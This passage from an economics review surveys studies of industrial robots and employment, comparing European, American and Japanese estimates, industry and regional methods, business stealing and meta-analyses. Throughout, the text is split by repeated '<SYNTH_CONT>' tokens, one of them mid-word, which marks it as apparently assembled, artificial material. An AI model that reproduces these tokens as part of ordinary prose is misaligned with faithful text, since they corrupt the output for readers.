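The rule for assigning unclassified robots to industries has little effect on the figures. Antón and colleagues used the breakdown from the three nearest years with data. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in an influential industry-level study, used all available years and a different assumption about how robots wear out. The two methods produce almost identical figures, but both assume that unclassified robots were spread across industries in the same way as classified ones, so their agreement does not show that this assumption is true.

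Suppose a country has 100 robots, of which 35 are known to be in car plants and 30 are unclassified. The usual rule assigns half of the unclassified robots to carmakers, for a total of 50, but the true number could be anywhere from 35 to 65. If only car robots affected employment, the estimated effect per robot could be about 30 percent too small or too large. An error of that size cannot explain a fourfold difference between studies or a change of sign, although errors that vary between countries could distort the estimates more.

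The problem is worse where the early data contain only a national total. Researchers then have to apply a later breakdown by industry to the 1990s, so they miss any change in which industries used robots.

Trade statistics on robot imports are an alternative source of data, but Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, point out that these statistics are unreliable for countries that use domestically made robots. That would be a serious drawback for Germany, which has its own robot makers.

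### Why comparisons of industries give different answers

Graetz and Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found no significant effect of robots on total hours worked. They also found that robots raised annual growth in output per hour by about 0.37 percentage points and reduced the share of hours worked by low-skilled people. Klenert, Fernández-Macías and Antón, whose results appear in the VoxEU column, found a positive link between robots and employment from 1995 to 2015.

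An industry comparison can link robots to better employment while a regional comparison of the same jobs links them to losses. Suppose a region has 10,000 car workers, 10,000 textile workers and 80,000 people in other jobs. The car plants add 300 robots and keep all their workers, while the textile mills buy none and dismiss 2,000 people. A second region has neither industry and loses no jobs. The industry with robots did better than the one without, but the region with robots lost 2 percent of its jobs while the other lost none. Both comparisons are correct, but neither shows whether robots contributed to the textile losses.

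Antón and colleagues give a similar explanation for the conflict between their two studies. They suggest that before 2005, industries with few robots lost more jobs in the exposed regions than industries with many robots gained. But in their regional estimates, almost all of the loss was in industry, broadly defined. If they are right, the jobs must have been lost mainly in other manufacturing, mining, utilities or construction, not in shops and offices.

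Comparing industries is also a problem because most of them bought hardly any robots, as Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner describe in *Robots at Work?*. From 1993 to 2007, manufacturing industries added an average of 1.97 robots per million hours worked, compared with 0.08 in farming, mining, construction, utilities and education. The results of Graetz and Michaels therefore depend heavily on comparing manufacturing with sectors such as farming and education, which differ from it in many other ways.

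Graetz and Michaels also measured robot adoption by each industry's rank instead of the number of robots it added. An industry in the middle of the ranking added 0.09 more robots per million hours worked than one at the 5th percentile, while one at the 95th percentile added 7.8 more than the middle one. Ranking treats these two gaps as equal, although the second is almost 90 times as large.

Bekhtiar and his colleagues repeated the analysis for manufacturing alone, then added controls for the age of the workforce. For wages and skills, they also controlled for changes in the share of women. The table shows their estimates from the 2021 version of the paper. The instrument is the share of hours in occupations that robots could replace. † and ‡ mark significance at the 10 and 5 percent levels.

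| Outcome | All industries | Manufacturing only | Manufacturing only, with added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +1.05 ‡ | +0.21 | +0.62 ‡ |
| Hourly wages | +0.09 ‡ | −0.01 | −0.02 † |
| Share of hours worked by low-skilled people | −8.6 ‡ | +0.8 | +0.3 |

With the added controls, the estimates again show a productivity gain, but not the wage gain or the loss for low-skilled workers. Wages instead fall slightly, which is closer to the regional evidence, where wages tended to fall or stay the same.

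Graetz and Michaels's other instrument fails more clearly. It depends on industries with more reaching and handling work later buying more robots. This holds across all industries, but within manufacturing, those with more of this work bought fewer. The instrument therefore mainly separates factories from other workplaces and does not identify which factories had the most use for robots.

The critique does not test the finding on total hours, so it does not show that robots reduced employment. But that finding depends on the same comparison between factories and other workplaces. The objection to that comparison applies less to the positive link that Klenert and his co-authors found when they looked only at manufacturing, though this link is still an association.

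The choice of countries also affects estimates that compare industries. According to Guarascio and colleagues, a study of European manufacturing by Reljic and others found that robots raised employment in countries such as Germany, France and Sweden but not in Europe's economic periphery.

### How firms can grow while regional employment falls

Studies of individual firms often find that those with robots hire more people. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found that firms in Spain that adopted robots between 1990 and 2016 produced more, added jobs and spent a smaller share of their costs on labour. In France, Aghion and co-authors linked automation to more jobs for both skilled and unskilled workers.

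Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo also found slightly higher employment in French firms that adopted robots, but lower employment in their industries as a whole. According to the summary by Guarascio and colleagues, a 20 percent increase in robot installations reduced industry employment by about 3.2 percent. The likely reason is that firms with robots took customers from their competitors, an effect known as business stealing.

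Suppose two firms each employ 1,000 people to make 1,000 machines. One buys robots and then needs 0.7 workers per machine. It cuts its price, raises its sales to 1,500 machines and employs 1,050 people. Its competitor sells only 600 machines and keeps 600 workers. Employment at the firm with robots has grown by 5 percent, but the two firms together have lost 350 of their 2,000 jobs. Comparing the two firms would make robots look good for employment, because the competitor's losses widen the gap between them.

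When a firm that adopts robots gains jobs and a competitor loses them, a regional study counts both changes if the firms are in the same region. If they are in different regions, the robot data do not include which region has the robots, and the usual formula gives both regions the same exposure for the same number of workers in the industry. Regional estimates therefore measure the combined result for the industry better than the automating firm's gain.

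Firms may also buy robots because they are growing. Benmelech and Zator suggest that many German firms used robots to cope with a shortage of workers. They found that firms with many robots added jobs, but that the effect on employment was slightly negative in the industries and regions most exposed to automation. But Antón and colleagues cite a survey of manufacturers in six European countries that found no correlation between robot use and employment.

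### What combined estimates show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and tests whether researchers tend to publish some kinds of result more than others. Guarascio and colleagues collected 644 estimates of the effect on employment from 33 studies of Europe, the United States and other countries. They converted each one into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

r = t / √(t² + df)

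Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of control variables. The average was −0.02. Correcting for publication bias changed it to between −0.006 and +0.024, depending on the method. The standard tests showed no significant publication bias in the employment results, but methods that give more weight to the most precise estimates suggest a slight bias towards negative estimates.

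These figures show that robots explain little of the variation in employment, but not how many jobs each robot adds or removes. An estimate two standard errors below zero gives a partial correlation of about −0.18 in a study with 115 degrees of freedom, but only −0.002 in one with 900,000. Some of the German estimates come from data on nearly 900,000 individual workers. Methods that give more weight to precise estimates rely heavily on such large samples, so a corrected average near zero does not rule out noticeable job losses in exposed regions.

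Across studies, estimates made without an instrumental variable were more favourable to employment by 0.08 on average, and estimates that followed individual workers were more favourable by 0.11. Estimates for the United States were clearly more negative. European estimates were also lower than those for other developed countries, and were close to zero overall. Long-term effects on employment tended to be worse than short-term ones, contrary to the idea that job gains arrive later, but this difference was not significant in every version of the analysis.

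The journal version, *Robots vs. workers. Evidence from a meta-analysis* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025), again reports a minimal overall effect, with worse outcomes in the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled occupations. In the working paper, the results for manufacturing and middle-skilled workers concern wages, so they are not evidence of job losses. Tier's master's thesis, *A meta-analysis of the effect of robotics upon labour employment*, covers a larger set of 2,438 estimates from 32 studies and also finds no clear relationship with employment and no publication bias.

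Meta-analyses of robots' effect on wages reach similar averages but differ on publication bias. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and Wages*, combined 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an effect close to zero. Logchies, Coupé and Reed (2024), in *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?*, also found no clear evidence of a sizeable effect in 2,586 estimates. Jurkat and colleagues found little publication bias in general, but a preference for negative results in research on the United States, whereas Guarascio and colleagues found that researchers published negative wage results more often. Jurkat and colleagues attributed most of the differences between estimates to the choice of countries and control variables.

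Productivity gains from robots could have offset job losses by making production cheaper and so raising demand. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, collected more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found at best a small gain and strong publication bias in favour of positive results. If the gains were small, they would have created few jobs in other sectors. Total employment could then have stayed the same only if robots displaced few workers, or if those workers found jobs for reasons unrelated to the robots.

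## How does Europe compare with the United States, Asia and elsewhere?

American regions lost about six jobs per robot between 1990 and 2007, more than most European studies found, while Japanese regions gained jobs. The United States and Germany lost about the same number of factory jobs per robot. The main difference was in other local sectors, which lost jobs in exposed American regions and gained them in exposed German ones.

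### American regions, 1990 to 2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 US commuting zones, which are groups of counties that approximate local labour markets. One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other zones. The employment rate counts only employees of private firms, but the results are similar when public employees and the self-employed are included. The rate is probably a share of the working-age population, because the conversion into jobs implies a population of about 200 million.

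The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, or roughly one per thousand workers. The local estimate implies that these robots reduced employment by 756,000 jobs, or about six jobs per robot.

Early European studies cite a working paper from 2017, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo reported almost the same local effects but a larger national one:

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | 2017 working paper | 2020 published version |
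|---|---|---|
| Local employment rate, in percentage points | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| Local wages, in percent | −0.73 | −0.77 |
| Local jobs per robot | −6.2 | about −6 |
| National employment rate, in percentage points | −0.34 (or −0.18) | −0.20 |
| National wages, in percent | −0.50 (or −0.25) | −0.42 |
| National jobs per robot | −5.6 (or −3) | −3.3 |

The figures in brackets count only the job losses in the industries most exposed to robots.

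Chiacchio and colleagues describe the European effect as smaller than the American one. For employment, they correctly compare their estimate with the local American figure of 0.37, but for wages they quote the national range of 0.25 to 0.5 percent instead of the comparable local effect of 0.73 percent. Their employment estimate implies a loss of about 2.6 jobs per robot among people aged 15 to 64, less than half the American figure. But Antón and colleagues estimate a loss of about 12 jobs per robot for 1995 to 2005, twice the American figure, so whether Europe lost fewer jobs per robot than the United States depends on the study.

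### Which American jobs disappeared

Manufacturing accounts for about a third of the American loss (0.16 of 0.45 points, in estimates that use European robot figures directly). Most of the rest was in construction, retail and personal services. About two of the six jobs lost per robot were therefore in manufacturing and four in other sectors.

Within manufacturing, employment fell in the industries that used many robots, including cars, plastics and chemicals, metals, electronics and food, but did not fall significantly in the others. This makes it more likely that robots were the cause, because a general decline in manufacturing would have affected the others too.

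Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the losses outside manufacturing to lower local spending. The spillover is large, at two other jobs lost for each factory job lost, but wages also fell, so people who kept their jobs had less to spend too. House prices and rents fell in the exposed areas, which fits this explanation.

The employment rate fell by 0.57 percentage points for men and 0.34 for women. Men lost mainly factory jobs, while women lost more jobs in other sectors. About three quarters of the additional people without work had left the labour force, and the rest were unemployed. No education group gained jobs, including people with a master's degree or doctorate.

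### Later checks of the American estimate

Mishel and Bivens (2017), in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, accept the local estimates but reject the national one because it relies on a trade model whose assumptions they consider unrealistic. They add that even the working paper's upper figure, 670,000 jobs over 17 years, is only about 40,000 jobs a year. The national figure in the published version is lower, at about 400,000 jobs in total. Chinese imports reduced local employment rates by about 1 percentage point, 2.5 times as much as robots did.

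Mishel and Bivens also argue that other information technology created many more jobs than robots destroyed. The evidence for this is weak, because in the published estimates for 1990 to 2007 the effect of such technology on employment is close to zero and not statistically significant.

The size of the American effect depends on the years. The next table shows the instrumented local estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo for one more robot per thousand workers:

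| Period | Employment rate, in percentage points | Hourly wages, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 | −0.77 |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 | −1.19 |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 | −1.13 |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 | −1.60 |

When the data extend to 2014, the job loss is smaller and the wage loss is larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that employment partly recovered as wages in the exposed areas fell.

Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, found a stronger reversal in the same 722 zones. They found that robots reduced employment in the earlier five-year intervals between 2005 and 2016 but increased it in the later ones. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2023), a Washington think tank, gives the size of the later gain in the title of its note on the study, *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs*.

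Such a large gain is as hard to take literally as the largest European losses. Chung and Lee found that the change came mainly from the car industry, where they argue that digital technology created new tasks. But American car production also collapsed in 2008 and 2009, and car regions regained jobs as it recovered. The estimate probably includes some of these as jobs created by robots.

*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change over time. Using the same method for 557 zones, the researchers found no loss of total employment between 2004 and 2016. Their margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 0.02 points per additional robot per thousand workers. Employment fell in the early years, barely changed around 2010 and rose afterwards. Among people aged 55 to 64, it rose by 0.28 points over the whole period.

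Their study, which is mainly about disability insurance, found that each additional robot per thousand workers reduced applications by about 8 per 100,000 people of working age. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that from 1990 to 2007 more people in exposed areas received disability and retirement benefits. The two results are consistent if robots pushed people out of work in the earlier period but not in the later one.

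Carmakers bought 81 percent of the robots that American firms added between 2004 and 2016. Altindag and colleagues calculate that, as a result, their estimates from 19 industries contain about as much independent information as two industries would provide. Their tests showed that the car industry's ups and downs could not explain the fall in disability applications, but they do not describe the same tests for employment.

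This concentration also casts doubt on Acemoglu and Restrepo's check of their standard errors, because cars dominate the earlier American estimates too. The check treated industries as the independent observations. Altindag and colleagues point out that this method needs many unrelated industry changes, and in their own data it produces standard errors that are far too small.

### Where Europe and America differ

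The table compares jobs gained or lost per robot. The figures from Chen and Frey assume that half the population has a job.

| Study | Place and years | Manufacturing | Other sectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | United States, 1990–2007 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Jestl | 23 European countries, 2001–2016 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
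| Chen and Frey | Spain, to 2007 | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Chen and Frey | Italy, to 2007 | −4 | −4 | −8 |

All four studies use the same basic method, so the figures are comparable, but the margins of error are wide, especially outside manufacturing.

Acemoglu et al. (2026), in an article accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, describe the German job losses as smaller than the American ones and note that growth outside manufacturing made up for them. The two countries differ much more in this offsetting growth than in the job losses, since German factories lost almost as many jobs per robot as American ones.

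Italy resembles the United States more than it resembles Germany or Spain, at least up to 2007. A good explanation therefore has to account for differences within Europe as well as between Europe and the United States.

The choice of years explains part of the gap between the American and European estimates. The American estimates became more favourable after about 2010, and those of Antón and colleagues for European industry became more favourable after 2005. Comparing America before 2007 with Europe up to 2014 or 2016 therefore exaggerates the difference. But timing cannot explain the German result, because total employment in Germany did not fall between 1994 and 2007.

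### Japan and the price of robots

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, found that cheaper robots raised employment in Japan between 1978 and 2017. They calculated robot prices for each type of use from Japan Robot Association records, which give the number and value of robots sold to each industry.

Robot prices fell at different rates depending on the type of robot. In 1982, makers of cars and other transport equipment spent 46 percent of their robot budgets on welding robots, which became steadily cheaper. Makers of electrical machinery spent 76 percent on assembly robots, whose prices fell less. The researchers weighted the price changes by each industry's initial mix of robots and compared employment across industries with larger and smaller price declines.

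A 1 percent fall in robot prices raised the number of robots by 1.54 percent and employment by 0.44 percent, so a 1 percent increase in robots was associated with about a 0.3 percent increase in employment. Output also rose as robots became cheaper, which suggests that lower production costs increased sales and led firms to hire more people.

The American study estimates the effect of robots taking over tasks that people used to do. The Japanese estimate is based on robot prices, and a lower price also makes robots cheaper for tasks they already do, which cuts costs without displacing anyone. Because the Japanese estimate combines this gain with the effect of new tasks for robots, it could be more favourable than the American one even if robots affected both countries in the same way.

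The method works only if robot prices reflect advances in technology and not demand from the industries that buy robots. Makers of electrical machinery and transport equipment bought 68 percent of the robots sold in Japan in 2017, so their demand could affect the price. Adachi and colleagues found similar results when they excluded these industries and when they used export prices instead.

They also compared Japanese commuting zones, using robot prices as the instrument. One more robot per thousand workers raised total employment in Japan by 2.2 percent, compared with their American estimate of −1.6 percent. These percentages imply 22 jobs gained per robot in Japan and 16 lost in the United States. The American figure is more than twice the loss of six jobs per robot that Acemoglu and Restrepo report, so the Japanese figure is not directly comparable with the European numbers of jobs per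 robot.

Almost all the Japanese gain was in manufacturing, with little change elsewhere. This is the opposite of the German pattern.

The Japanese study also provides little evidence about the years from 1995 to 2005. Japanese firms installed robots rapidly in the 1980s, but the stock per worker stopped growing in the 1990s and later fell, partly because manufacturing was shrinking. Robots and factory jobs therefore rose and then fell together, which would link robots to higher employment even if robots created no jobs. Using prices should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

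Adachi and colleagues cite Robert Dekle (2020), who also found that robots increased employment in Japan. Dekle compared industries instead of regions. He predicted robot use from the growth of computer memory, combined with how easily robots could replace each industry's workers, and from the ageing of the population. Agreement between the two studies strengthens the case for a positive effect within Japanese industries, but Dekle's results cannot be compared directly with the European regional estimates.

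### China, South Korea and lower-income countries

China had too few robots between 1995 and 2005 for a useful comparison with Europe. The number of robots per worker began to grow faster there than in the European Union and the United States only after 2009, according to Chiacchio and colleagues. Estimates for China therefore cover newer robots and a very different period of economic growth.

South Korea is a closer match because its robot stock grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s, as Germany's did. Kim (2026), cited by Altindag and colleagues, found that robots reduced South Korean workers' injury compensation claims, especially for permanent disabilities. This suggests that robots took over some dangerous work. But the study measures claims per insured worker, so it does not show whether employment rose or fell.

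Robots in Europe and the United States could also affect employment in poorer countries that export there. If a firm buys robots and brings production home, a supplier abroad may close. The regional studies would count any new jobs at the firm but not the jobs lost at the supplier, so they do not measure the effect of robots on employment worldwide.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Stronger employment protection is a common explanation for Europe's smaller job losses, but researchers have tested it only indirectly. Dauth and colleagues found smaller factory job losses in the more unionized parts of Germany, though the difference was within the margin of error. Countries with stricter dismissal laws also did not consistently have smaller losses. Italy's laws were strict, yet its estimated losses up to 2007 were at least as large as those in the United States.

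Job protection applies first to people who already have factory jobs, but the European and American estimates differ mostly outside manufacturing. Protection could still matter indirectly, because people who keep their jobs also keep spending locally. This would fit the American losses in retail and construction, but it is a conjecture. Chen and Frey point out that results differed among the Nordic countries despite their similar labour market institutions, and they leave the role of institutions to future research.

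**Retraining within firms** is better documented, but only for Germany, where records show that many workers moved to new tasks in their original plants. The American study does not follow individual workers, so it cannot show whether this happened less often in the United States. It does find that no occupation gained jobs, which suggests that few displaced workers moved into new kinds of work locally. Retraining is therefore a plausible but untested explanation for the gap. Like employment protection, it is hard to reconcile with the similar factory job losses per robot in both countries.

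The **existing stock of robots** could matter if the first robots displace the most workers. Chen and Frey use this argument to explain the large estimates for Norway and the United Kingdom, but they do not test it directly. In 1995 the United States had only slightly fewer robots per worker than Europe as a whole, too small a difference to explain much. Germany, which had far more, fits the theory better. The Japanese study contradicts it, finding gains even though it begins when the country had very few robots.

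The evidence is mixed on whether strong exports protect jobs from robots. Robots might eliminate fewer jobs where manufacturers can sell the additional output abroad, and the rise in Japanese output as robots became cheaper is consistent with this. But output also grew in American industries with many robots. Between 1992 and 2007, it rose by 2 to 4 percent a year in cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products, after deducting purchased materials and services. Employment still fell in the industries that adopted robots, so higher output alone was evidently not enough to protect jobs.

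Competition from more automated countries probably does not explain the American losses either, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects after allowing for it. But that result does not show whether strong exports protected jobs in Germany.

Separate estimates for car plants give some support to an explanation based on the car industry. In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the total employment rate by 0.46 points in the car industry and by 0.37 points elsewhere. For Germany, Chen and Frey estimate reductions of 0.05 points for robots in the car industry and 0.87 points for robots elsewhere. Germany's smaller overall loss comes entirely from robots in car plants, which would make sense if German carmakers were better able to expand their sales than American ones. The comparison is rough, because the two studies use different populations and the German estimate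 for other industries is implausibly large.
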